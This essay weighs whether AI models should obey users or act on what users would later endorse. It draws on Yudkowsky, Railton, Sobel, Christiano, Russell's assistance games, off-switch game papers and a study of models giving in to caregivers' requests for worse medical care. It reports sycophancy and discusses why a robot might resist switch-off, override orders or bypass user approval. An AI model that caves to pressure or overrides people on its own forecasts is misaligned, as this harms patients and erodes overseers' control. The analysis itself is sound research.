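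A warning is little use if the person doesn't believe it. Some users in the conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed had taken up conspiracy theories and acted on them, and a sentence of caution might not have moved them. Defenders can reply that an assistant can do what someone asks without agreeing with them. It can help a user write a letter to a relative, for example, while saying plainly that it sees no evidence for the accusation in it. That reply is harder to accept when the letter is likely to end the relationship, and defenders have to accept that some competent people will use a system that follows their instructions to do themselves serious damage.

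### The impulsive request

Impulses are harder, because the person may know every relevant fact. Mill's exception for people too excited to reflect permits some intervention, and Joel Feinberg developed it in *Harm to Self* (1986). His "soft paternalism" allows others to stop someone from harming themselves when the choice is not substantially voluntary, or to stop them briefly to find out whether it is. On this basis, an assistant could hold an angry midnight message for ten minutes and then ask whether to send it.

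But the AI would have to judge the user's state of mind from a few lines of text, and if it may delay anything it considers impulsive, it regains much of the discretion that this view would deny it. In law, one bad evening would not end an agent's authority. Under section 3.08, a person's loss of capacity ends that authority only when the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the person to lack capacity.

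A cleaner solution is to let people decide in advance. Someone who knows their own habits can tell the assistant to hold any message to a former partner until morning, and the delay is then something they asked for. But the same person may say at midnight, "Ignore that and send it." If the assistant always obeys the latest instruction, it will send the message, which defeats the purpose of the rule. The user could say when making the rule that it overrides later instructions, but then the assistant must disobey one stated wish to obey another.

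### When someone else pays

The argument that people have a right to make their own mistakes applies when they bear the consequences themselves. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, October 2026) tested what AI models do when the user asks on behalf of somebody else. The researchers built 450 cases from clinical guidelines and professional reference materials, 150 each about children, older adults and animals. In every case, a simulated parent, adult child or pet owner asked a model playing a doctor or vet for advice.

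The researchers wrote 13 versions of each case, keeping the medical facts fixed and varying what the caregiver said. In the neutral version, the caregiver stated no preference. In another, they asked for a treatment that the evidence showed to be worse. In some versions, the caregiver also expressed distress, for example, or appealed to practical difficulties. Conversations ran for up to five replies, and an AI judge identified the first reply that recommended inappropriate care. To measure how often a model moved from appropriate to inappropriate advice, the researchers counted only cases in which its first answer to the neutral question had been appropriate.

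| Model | First neutral answer appropriate | Inappropriate by fifth reply, no preference stated | Inappropriate by fifth reply, worse treatment requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.4% | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.1% | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.9% | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 88.0% | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 74.4% | 40.8% | 74.9% |

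When caregivers asked for the right treatment instead of worse care, failure rates stayed close to those in the neutral conversations, so stating a preference did not by itself cause the failures. For most failures that followed a request for worse care, the judge rated the potential harm as moderate or severe.

Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate care in 7.1% of its first replies to a request for worse treatment, and the cumulative figure rose to 42.0% after a single follow-up message. This raises a concern about a policy of warning once and then obeying. In one conversation, the model maintained its clinical objections to acid-suppressing medicine for a baby who was spitting up and still offered it. That might be a respectful compromise for an adult choosing their own treatment, but here the person asking was not the one who would take the medicine.

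The numbers probably overstate how often this would happen in practice. The caregivers were simulated and kept pressing for the worse treatment, and the AI judge may have been too harsh. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations about children and older adults. On a matched subset, they also found that a request for worse care raised the failure rate, but by 20.0 and 16.7 percentage points, compared with 46.7 for the judge.

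Defenders of obedience can reasonably reply that the request about the baby calls for accurate advice. A parent who asks a doctor what to do presumably wants the child to get better, even if the parent would like a different answer, so changing the advice to please them fails to do what they asked. The parent's right to run their own life also does not extend to choosing bad treatment for someone else. Mishra and colleagues cite professional guidance that people who decide for a patient should follow the patient's known wishes or best interests.

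The models did not seem to distinguish between a patient's own request and one made by someone else. In 112 of the cases about older adults, the researchers had either the patient or the patient's adult child ask for the same worse treatment. The request raised the failure rate by 35.4 percentage points when it came from the patient and 33.4 when it came from the child, which is well within the margin of error. When a caregiver had asked for worse care, the models asked about the patient's preferences, or recommended checking them, in only 12.6% of the replies where they first went wrong. The main measure assesses whether the plan is clinically sound, so it can't show whether a model was giving in to a patient or respecting a competent adult's choice. But a model that applied Mill's principle would treat the two requests differently.

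A defender could also say that the models needed better instructions. In the cases about children, the researchers tried telling the model to put appropriate care for the patient first while acknowledging the caregiver's preferences. This helped, but the models still often gave way to the caregiver. With caregivers who had an assigned manner and also asked for worse care, failures fell from 56.7% to 42.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 40.1% to 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 80.8% to 77.2% for Qwen 3 8B.

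Barak lists "overly obedient AI" among the risks that would remain even if his own proposal worked. He recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whose disobedience may have prevented a nuclear war, and doubts that any government would willingly deploy an AI that would do the same. His remedies include keeping people in charge of high-stakes decisions, with real power to say no, and requiring any AI a government uses to put the constitution and other laws before the government's orders. The Restatement similarly limits an agent's duty to lawful instructions.

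Harms accepts that a purely corrigible system would build a bioweapon if its principal confirmed the order after repeated warnings, and he considers misuse probably the greatest flaw of his approach. His safeguard is to choose the principal carefully and have the system treat ordinary users as people the principal has told it to help, within limits. A hospital running such a system could forbid it to recommend unnecessary medicine for babies, and a parent would have no authority to lift the ban.

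## The case for acting on what the person would later endorse

Some people think an AI should do what a person would later endorse, even when that differs from the request. Their case starts with requests based on a simple mistake.

### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for box A. His helper knows that it is in box B. The helper could tell Fred, open both boxes so he can look, or hand him box B. Quietly moving the diamond into box A would give Fred both what he asked for and what he was after. The helper could even let him make the mistake, to teach him to choose more carefully. But a helper who hands over box A and sees no problem has not really helped him. Yudkowsky describes what went wrong in four ways:

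1. Fred was disappointed when he opened box A, and would have been happier opening box B.
2. One can predict that Fred will look back and wish he had chosen box B, whereas he would have been satisfied with box B.
3. Fred wanted the box with the diamond in it, and chose box A only because he guessed that it was the one.
4. If Fred had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen box B.

Only the second description is a forecast of regret. The first is a comparison of how Fred would feel, the third is about what he was trying to get, and the fourth is about his informed preference. In other cases, some of these descriptions can be true while others are false, but all four are true of Fred, so they are easy to mistake for the same complaint.

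| What happens | Happier with the alternative? | Later wishes for the alternative? | Mistaken about how to get what they wanted? | Would have chosen differently if informed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fred opens box A and finds it empty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fred never opens box A, and dies believing he owned a diamond | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fred asks for an honest opinion of his poem, and it hurts | Yes | No | No | No |
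| Someone deletes a former partner's photographs and misses them three years later | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps |

A helper who cares about Fred's informed preference has a reason to mention the diamond even if Fred is never going to open the box, while a helper who cares only about preventing regret does not. A helper who wants Fred to feel good would praise the poem, though Fred would not thank them for it if he found out why.

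The photographs are harder to classify because the owner knew what deletion meant, but their values later changed. Whether they would have chosen differently if informed depends on whether a forecast of their later feelings counts as a relevant fact, and whether they would have cared about that forecast at the time.

"What the person would later endorse" could mean their later judgement or their informed preference. Yudkowsky's proposal starts from the informed preference.

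### Decision and volition

Fred's *decision* is to take box A, but there is a sense in which he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his *volition*. To work out someone's volition, a system has to take what it knows about the person and change part of it, such as their beliefs about the boxes. The result depends heavily on which changes it makes. Yudkowsky jokes that someone could imagine Fred replaced with a potted plant, interpret the waving of its leaves, and call the result Fred's volition.

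He proposes several changes to the person. They would know more, as in the case of the boxes, and think faster or for longer. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear. They would also have "grown up farther together" with other people, since nobody's views develop in isolation, and would be more like the person they wish they were.

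This last change goes well beyond correcting facts. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but rationalises the decision by saying that Steve hurts people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his earlier plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. He compares Fred's predictable regret to his regret about the box, though he accepts that this case requires more extrapolation.

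Yudkowsky's full proposal concerns humanity as a whole rather than one person's everyday requests. It would look for wishes that people's extrapolated volitions share, and use them to decide what a superintelligent system should do or whether something else should replace it. But acting on one person's volition also requires knowing when to trust the extrapolation, and he suggested three measures for this, which he called ad hoc.

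*Spread* is how unpredictable the volition is. If there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, and nothing the system can find out would settle whether you will, your volition about bananas is spread out.

*Muddle* is how much a person's volition contradicts itself. If you would not want a banana once you had it, but would complain indignantly if you didn't get one, your volition is muddled.

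*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to you as you are now. At a short distance, you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At a medium distance, it would seem obvious only after a long education and much argument. At a long distance, you would find it incomprehensible, which is different from finding it outrageous or annoying.

The suitcase fee on the flight to Lisbon is a short-distance case, because the traveller needs only a sentence to see why another fare is better. In a much longer-distance case, Yudkowsky reimagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what Fred would want its code to look like. Fred would need years of study to answer, and he would probably write a different program depending on how those years changed him. But even before any study, he would not want anyone to build a machine that covered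 the solar system in paperclips.

### Stopping and starting

This last example suggests that people may agree with their future selves about what to avoid even when nobody can predict what those selves would want instead. Yudkowsky argues that an AI should be far more willing to hold back from an action because it predicts regret than to take one because it predicts approval.

He supposes that our distant future selves have an 80% chance of placing enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. That may be a poor reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake today, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. As distance and spread increase, the case for encouraging an action should weaken much faster than the case for preventing one.

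Preventing one outcome usually takes less control over someone's future than bringing one about. If a person's year could go 1,000 ways, ruling one out leaves 999, while steering them into one leaves only that one. Mistakenly blocking an outcome therefore tends to harm them less than mistakenly imposing one. So an assistant that expects its user to regret an angry message might have grounds to hold it until morning. It would need a much better forecast before sending an apology the user had never asked for, even if it expected them to be glad of it.

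But stopping can be as hard to reverse as acting. If one seat remains on Friday's flight and the AI doesn't book it, someone else may take it, and the traveller may regret losing the seat more than they would have regretted the bad connection. The argument is strongest when waiting leaves both options open.

Yudkowsky also thought that when spread and muddle are high, a young system should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess.

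Later in the same essay, he writes that the rules linking influence to agreement no longer belong in the starting design, because they might make it too hard to replace that design with a better one. He reclassifies them as features of a world that people might choose to live in, and adds that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. But the argument about the harm from mistakes does not depend on whether the rules are in the starting design, and it also applies to much more limited systems than the one he had in mind.

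### Friends and genies

Yudkowsky argues that a person helping a friend should not extrapolate the friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He gives two reasons: people extrapolate too unreliably, and they have evolved too strong a tendency to meddle in each other's lives. He mentions parents and children as an exception that society recognises.

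Yudkowsky does not extend this limit to a machine that grants wishes. Suppose someone gives Fred a genie that explains why his wish is dangerous, but grants it once Fred tells it to stop talking back and follow orders. Yudkowsky doesn't think that person has helped Fred, and he sees little moral difference between murdering someone with a genie and murdering them with a bullet.

The story of the genie directly challenges the policy of warning someone once and then obeying. The challenge is strongest when the wish could kill and the person cannot understand why. Fred comes from a place where nobody has the concepts he would need to understand the warning, so hearing it does not make his choice an informed one. The owner of the drive understands what it means to have no backup of their photographs, so the story gives an assistant little reason to refuse them.

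Some of Yudkowsky's reasons for restraining friends still apply when the helper is a machine. A machine might lack the human urge to meddle, but it may still misjudge what a person would later endorse. It needs a record of good forecasts before it is given more latitude than a friend has. One attempt to improve those forecasts is to train the machine on ratings that people give after seeing the consequences. In the meantime, a developer who worries about lethal wishes can build a system that refuses them without giving it a general power to act on predicted regret.

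### The Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy

Systems can use a model of the person much more modestly than Yudkowsky's genie would. *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, ranks these uses. It describes a hypothetical AI that draws up plans for a task and submits them to people for approval.

An AI system with no understanding of what people want may, when told to cure a patient's cancer, propose removing the tumour in a way that kills the patient. Somebody then has to notice and veto the plan.

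The next level is "Do What You Don't Know I Dislike". The system has a general idea of what matters to people, including their health, so its first plan already seals the blood vessels that the surgery cuts. People still check the plan, but they need fewer rounds of questions to reach a good one.

At "Do What You Know I Understood", the system also models what people believe, and reports any difference between what they expect to happen and what it predicts. For example, the surgeons might assume that the patient will be able to speak afterwards when the system predicts otherwise.

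"Do What I Know I Mean" requires a psychological model that predicts people's behaviour and reveals their preferences. After reading a lot of human writing, the system can guess that you want the cancer cured because you want the patient to be healthy.

A system at the "Do What I Don't Know I Mean" level goes further by detecting when another fact might change your mind. Fred's request for box A and the traveller who has not heard about the suitcase fee are both examples.

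The top level is extrapolated volition, where the system does what it thinks you would tell it to do if you were as intelligent as it is, and perhaps better at reflecting and weighing arguments.

A system can move up a level without taking more decisions away from the user. When it spots a fact that might change the user's mind, Arbital advises it to warn them instead of doing what it thinks they would have said, unless its developers trust its model of the user a great deal. Using the model only to flag problems may also be safer than using it to invent plans, since a system that pursues such a complicated goal would be harder to train and more likely to break.

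Another danger is that people may become complacent and stop checking the system's plans when it guesses right 99% of the time rather than 99.999999%. At 20 requests a day, a system that is right 99% of the time makes a wrong guess every five days on average, while one that is right 99.999999% of the time makes one roughly every 13,700 years. After four good days in a row, a user could easily believe they have the more reliable system.

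The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a target between the top two levels, called "short-term preferences-on-reflection". *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* explains this as the near-term outcome you would choose after thinking it over at length. In its example of the chess program AlphaZero, the long-term goal is to win. The program's short-term preference is the move its neural network suggests immediately, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it chooses after searching many continuations.

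Christiano's target allows as much reflection as extrapolated volition might, but limits its subject. An assistant could consider very carefully which flight the traveller would want on Friday without deciding that they ought to move to Lisbon. The target includes wishes such as staying in control of the AI and being well informed. Christiano thinks these wishes only make sense on reflection, because a user may not be able to tell whether they are in control.

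A system that acts on what its user would later endorse could still refuse to be switched off, much like one that predicts its user will regret stopping it. Christiano accepts that developers may want to make a system correctable in all cases, even where people would not prefer this on reflection. He also accepts that a particular process of reflection could go wrong, for instance by producing a selfish person whose values oppose the user's current ones.

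### What an informed self would want

Philosophers had similar ideas before anyone applied them to AI. On a full-information account, what is good for you is roughly what you would want if you knew the facts about your options, including what it would be like to live with each. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) traces this approach to Mill, who also defended a person's right to cross an unsafe bridge. Mill held that if people fully acquainted with two options prefer one, apart from any moral considerations, that option is better for them.

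Richard Brandt gave this idea a psychological form in 1979. He considered a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind at the right moments. The traveller would picture the airport bench clearly, several times, while looking at the cheap fare. If they still wanted the ticket, the desire would be rational.

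The best-known version is in *Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986). Railton observes that what we want often reflects ignorance or confusion, "as hindsight attests". If knowing something better would make me wish I had never sought it, my wanting it now is little evidence that it is good for me. He therefore imagines A+, a version of a person, A, who has complete and vivid knowledge of A and A's situation and reasons flawlessly about how to achieve A's ends. On his account, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to seek if A+ were about to take A's place.

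Railton's example is Lonnie, who is travelling abroad, feels miserable, and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. Lonnie-Plus, the version of Lonnie who knows this, would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, although Lonnie would find them distasteful. Tad, another traveller in the same condition, wants clear fluids, drinks them and feels better.

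The question is what a fully informed version of a person (A+) would want for the actual person (A), because the two have different needs. If A wants to see a film, A should look up when it starts, but A+ would already know.

David Enoch asks why an account like this should correct people's desires at all. It makes sense to put a new battery in a watch because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. But if things are good for people because people want them, there seems to be no independent fact that better-informed desires could get right. Sobel replies that the correction concerns facts about the options. A woman may be desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. In a sense, she doesn't want the marriage she would actually have, because she wants the one she falsely imagines.

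This helps explain why handing Fred an empty box seems unhelpful, but it does not show that anyone may override him. Railton's theory is about what is good for Lonnie, and a waiter could accept it and still bring him the milk. We need a further argument that a system is entitled to act on informed preferences, particularly once the person has heard the facts and repeated the request.

### Whether there is an informed self to consult

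Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the full-information approach is unworkable. His objection begins with the claim that some experiences, such as first kisses, can only be judged by having them. To compare all the first kisses you might have, you would have to experience them, but after several you could no longer experience the next one as someone who had never kissed anybody. The same difficulty affects whole lives, since living one can leave a person unable to live another with an open mind.

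The informed self might live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88, 2013) summarises Sobel's objections to this. Someone who suddenly remembers thousands of lives sees them from a perspective that no one living them had, and may misjudge them. The process might also drive the person insane.

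Sobel also objects that a person's perspective changes over time. An informed version of you at 20 and another at 60 might give conflicting advice, and choosing one of them seems arbitrary. An informed self who had known far better lives might even conclude that yours was not worth living, much as people might judge life after a severe brain injury against life before it.

According to Norlin's 1995 review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Connie Rosati argued that even if the informed self exists, you may have no reason to care what it wants. Your informed self needs empathy to understand how freely pointing out your friends' faults hurts them. If you have no empathy, its wishes may mean as little to you as a chocolate lover's order means to someone who hates chocolate.

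Rosati also doubts that the informed self is a coherent idea. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of stubborn insensitivity changes what kind of person you are. Someone who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so adaptable that they had no personality of their own from which to prefer either. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a person is very hard to imagine, not that they are impossible.

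Muehlhauser and his co-author argue that a practical system can work despite objections that would defeat a philosophical definition. Railton needs A+ to give a definite answer in every case, because A+ is part of his account of what it is for something to be good for someone. An AI needs only a reasonably accurate way to find out what is good for them. They suggest a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The system would model many versions of the person, developed from different starting points and along different paths, and let them vote and trade to reach a decision. No single version would have to live every life. But no member could compare all the options, and a badly chosen parliament could be full of people driven mad by their lives. A reader also asked why voting should settle disagreements within one person when people don't accept it as a final answer to disagreements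 with each other.

Yudkowsky also replied to the essay, saying that dealing with many voices had been on his list from the start and that Bostrom's parliament was the best model so far. He questioned the assumption that the right verdict on a life comes from having lived it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want a system to give him heroin for that reason. The system would then have to decide which later selves to trust, and it couldn't do so only by how much they know or how much they have experienced.

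### Acting without a single informed self

Much of the view holds even if Sobel and Rosati are right, because most requests do not require a choice between whole lives. Fred needs one fact about a box, and learning it would leave him almost the same person. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts that demand complete knowledge. They might not apply to an account that asked what people would want if they knew as much as they are capable of knowing. *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of the debate by the writer known as Gwern, quotes the philosopher Mark Murphy making a similar point about theories that require less information. Sobel himself wrote in 2009 that informed-desire accounts were still the most plausible ones available.

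Railton's theory also offers a way to do without the imaginary adviser. He says that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and circumstances, and that Lonnie-Plus's wishes merely reflect those facts. A system could therefore check for dehydration without simulating anyone. This works less well when the facts do not favour one option so plainly. Railton admits that giving someone enough information to become A+ may alter the desires one hoped to measure. He suggests that one could reach A+ through many small changes in belief, but this depends on the order of the changes making no difference, which he calls a "big 'if'".

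The objections are stronger when a choice would change the person making it. For example, someone might ask an assistant to turn down a job abroad when the assistant predicts they would love living there. They might end up equally happy with their choice whether they moved or stayed. If no informed version of the person could judge impartially between those two lives, the assistant has no basis for claiming that the request goes against what the person really wants.

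Even when informed versions of a person would disagree about what is best, a system may be able to identify options they would all reject. Suppose it models five informed versions of a traveller, who care to different degrees about money, sleep and emissions. They disagree about the best flight, but all five reject one that requires a night on an airport bench. The system can advise against that flight without deciding which version is the real traveller. Their agreement proves little, however, if the same modelling error affects all five. According to LessWrong's entry on coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky wanted an AI to act only on the parts of an extrapolated volition that cohere, and to keep options open where they don't.

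The case for acting on later endorsement is therefore strongest when the person would readily agree if someone explained. But this is also when a system has least need to act on its own prediction. If the traveller is awake, the assistant can mention the suitcase fee and let them choose. Acting on a forecast makes a practical difference mainly when the system can't reach the person in time, such as when the airline cancels the traveller's connection at three in the morning and another flight has one good seat left.

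Sometimes an explanation fails even over a short distance. Yudkowsky imagines a Fred who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but who would be bewildered and indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition muddled, which by his own rule is a reason not to act boldly on it. A helper could give Fred box A, as he asked, and keep box B somewhere safe.

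## The case for treating a wish as evidence and asking

Russell agrees with those who favour acting on later endorsement that a machine should aim at what a person would prefer, which may differ from what they said. But he also doubts, as defenders of obedience do, that the machine's guess about this is good enough to act on. A passage from his 2019 book, reprinted by Gardels in *Human-Compatible AI*, proposes that machines learn to predict "which life that person would prefer" while remaining aware that the predictions are highly uncertain and incomplete.

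The podcast 80,000 Hours sums up his design in three principles. The machine's objective is to achieve what people want, it isn't sure what that is, and it finds out by observing their behaviour. A request is one piece of that behaviour. A traveller's request for the cheapest flight to Lisbon is strong evidence that they care about price, but much weaker evidence that they would spend a night on an airport bench to save four euros.

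An *assistance game* puts these principles into mathematical form. Its two players, a person and a machine, receive the same score. The score depends on the person's preferences, which the machine is not given, so the machine can do well only by working out what the person wants. It asks when the answer is likely to raise the score by more than asking lowers it, so it needs no separate rule about when to ask.

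### Why an uncertain machine lets people stop it

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is *U*. The person knows *U*, but the robot knows only its possible values and their probabilities. The robot can act at once, which is worth the average of *U*. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

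Suppose the person always decides correctly, allowing the action when *U* is positive and stopping it when *U* is negative. Waiting then replaces every bad result of acting at once with 0, and replaces some of the zeros from switching off with good results. It is never worse than either option, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks that both good and bad results are possible. The robot has no reason to disable the switch, because if the person presses it, the robot learns that the action would have had a bad result.

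The advantage of waiting over the next best option is either the gain the robot expects from good results or the loss it expects from bad ones, each multiplied by its probability, whichever is smaller. Waiting helps only if both are above zero. A robot that is certain of *U* gains nothing by waiting, even if the person is a perfect judge.

If the person can make mistakes, a robot that is certain does better by not waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, since the car knows what it should do and the toddler would not press the switch for good reasons. They also worked out the case of a person who errs at random, mostly when little is at stake, and a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting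 is then

σ² × *r* − |μ| × *c*

where *r* measures how strongly the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and *c* is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting pays when the robot is unsure and the person's decisions track what is good for them. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a fallible person: the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

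Making a machine as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies is safer to switch off but less useful, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from.

### A worked example

Suppose someone asks an assistant to delete a folder of photographs, and the assistant is 80% sure they will be content with the deletion. A deletion they are content with is worth 10, one they regret is worth −100, and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking a question first subtracts 1. For now, assume that people answer reliably, so anyone who would regret the deletion says no when asked.

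| Case | Delete at once | Ask, then do as the person says | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret costs 100, reliable answers | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 | 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 | 0 |
| Regret costs 5, reliable answers | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 | 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 | 0 |
| Regret costs 100, half of those who would regret it say yes | −12 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 − 1 = −3 | 0 |

In the first case, the assistant should ask. This is the off-switch game with a penalty for waiting. The expected gain from good results is 8 and the expected loss from bad ones is 20, so the answer is worth 8, the smaller of the two, and the penalty for asking is 1. With these stakes, asking is best whenever the assistant's confidence is between 10% and 99%. Below 10% it should leave the photographs alone, and above 99% it should delete them without asking.

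In the second case, the person can get the photographs back from a recycle bin, so a mistake causes a loss of only 5. The expected loss from bad results falls to 1, the same as the loss from asking, so asking is no longer better. An assistant that makes its actions easy to undo can therefore ask less often.

### When people say yes to something they will regret

In the third case, half of the people who would regret the deletion say yes anyway, perhaps because they are impatient or have not thought about how they will feel in three years. Out of 100 people, 80 will be content, and all say yes. Of the 20 who will regret it, 10 say no and 10 say yes. An assistant that asks and obeys now scores −3 on average, which is worse than doing nothing.

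Of the 90 people who say yes, 80 will be content, so a yes raises the assistant's confidence from 80% to about 89%. Deleting the photographs is then worth 8/9 × 10 − 1/9 × 100, or about −2.2, and the assistant would need to be about 91% sure to break even. The best choice by this calculation is to refuse a wish that the person has just confirmed. If the assistant will refuse after either answer, it might as well refuse without asking.

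The off-switch result doesn't guarantee that the person is protected here, because it assumes they know what the action is worth to them when they decide. Someone who will later regret a choice often doesn't know that yet.

The three positions differ here. A defender of obedience deletes the photographs because the person understood the question and the decision was theirs. Someone who would act on later endorsement keeps them if they trust the forecast. The assistant in an assistance game is not committed to either rule. It asks because answers are informative, so it stops relying on them when they become less informative, and with these numbers it refuses to delete the photographs.

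One could try to restore the person's authority by assigning it a numerical value. People may resent an assistant that asks for confirmation and then ignores it, and they may want to make their own decisions. If refusing after the person says yes harms them by more than 2.2, the assistant should delete the photographs. Many defenders of obedience would find this unsatisfactory, because the person's right to decide would still give way whenever the predicted regret was large enough.

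The result is also fragile. If 40% of the people who would regret the deletion said yes, instead of 50%, acting on a yes would break even. An assistant would need a very good record of people's later judgements to tell 40% from 50%.

### What a warning can do

More clarifying questions would not help much. If the assistant asks, "Do you mean the folder from 2019?", a person who will regret the deletion can still say yes, because that is the folder they meant. A warning such as "These are the only copies" can change the decision.

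Suppose the warning changes the minds of 8 of the 10 people who would have said yes and regretted it, deters nobody else, and lowers the score by 1. Then 82 people say yes, and only 2 of them will regret it. Warning and then obeying is worth 8 − 2 − 1 = 5, and acting on a yes is worth about 7.3. The assistant can follow the person's decision without lowering its score, and the three answers agree again.

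This works for regret caused by ignorance, but much less well for regret caused by a change in values. A warning can also frighten away people who would have been content, and each of them loses a result worth 10.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a machine knows things that the person does not. In one example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

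| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | Files deleted: +3 | Computer crashes: −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | Files not deleted: −1 | Files deleted faster: +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission without mentioning which code it has, users of version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code would lower their score by 1 on average. Users of version 2.0 should agree, and the overall average score is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about the other code. The assistant therefore has a reason to bypass the user, even though the user is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

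If the assistant could say which code it had, users would approve only the code that matches their computer, and the average score would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues proved more generally that a machine that can tell the person everything it has observed can always leave the decision to them without lowering the score. This gives formal support to warning users, though the proof assumes that people are rational and that communicating does not itself lower the score.

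The same theorem applies in reverse, so if the person can tell the machine everything they have observed, the machine can make every decision alone without lowering the score. The theorem is a reason to pool what both know, but it does not settle who should decide. Partial warnings from the machine can also make it ask less often. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which letting the machine send one more kind of message changes it from always asking permission to almost never asking.

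### What disobedience gains and risks

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) uses a formal model to study the trade-off between following orders and serving the person who gives them. A person gives a robot a series of orders. The person knows what they want but sometimes orders the wrong thing, mostly when the options are close in value. The robot uses the orders as evidence of the person's preferences and takes the action that best fits its estimate of them. It can't ask questions, so it can only obey an order or override it.

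Milli and colleagues measured a robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order, and its "autonomy advantage" as how much better its choice is, on average, than the one the person ordered. They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person never errs. With a fallible person, the robot does better by sometimes disobeying, and as it learns, it comes to follow orders only when they are the best option. People who make more mistakes eventually gain more from such a robot, but the gain takes longer because their orders are poorer evidence.

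These proofs assume that the robot has an accurate model of the person. In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave some robots a model that left out features the person cared about. Those robots disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. For example, an assistant that models travellers as caring only about price, comfort and journey time will treat a request for a long stopover as a mistake, even if the traveller wants to visit a friend in that city. Adding features that did not matter to the person did much less harm. It made the robots more obedient, and they still did better than a robot that obeyed blindly.

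The paper suggests a way for a robot to detect that its model is poor. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain each one on its own. If it often can't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, this improved the results of robots whose models lacked features and did not worsen the results of the others.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should "err on the side of obedience" in the meantime. This supports deleting the photographs once the person says yes, despite the calculated value of −2.2, because that figure depends on a model of regret that may be wrong. But the people in their simulations make random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many orders. Someone who consistently underestimates how much they will miss things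 makes the same mistake every time, and a robot that learns from their orders could become more and more confident that the orders reflect what they want.

### REVOIR

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, applied this kind of calculation to language models. Their method, REVOIR, needs no additional training. Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. They might mean the 1947 film, the 1994 remake or one of the television versions. REVOIR goes through four steps:

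1. It forms a belief about what the user means. The language model proposes several interpretations, five in the question-answering tests, and scores how well each one fits the conversation. The scores become weights that add up to 1.
2. It estimates the value of acting. It drafts an answer, judges how good that answer would be under each interpretation, takes the weighted average and subtracts any cost to the user. If the user can correct a bad answer, it adds the expected benefit of trying again after a correction.
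3. It estimates the value of asking. It drafts several questions and simulates how the user would reply to each one under each interpretation. It then updates the weights and estimates how good its next answer would be, less the cost of reading the question and writing the reply.
4. It asks the best question if asking has the higher value, and otherwise acts.

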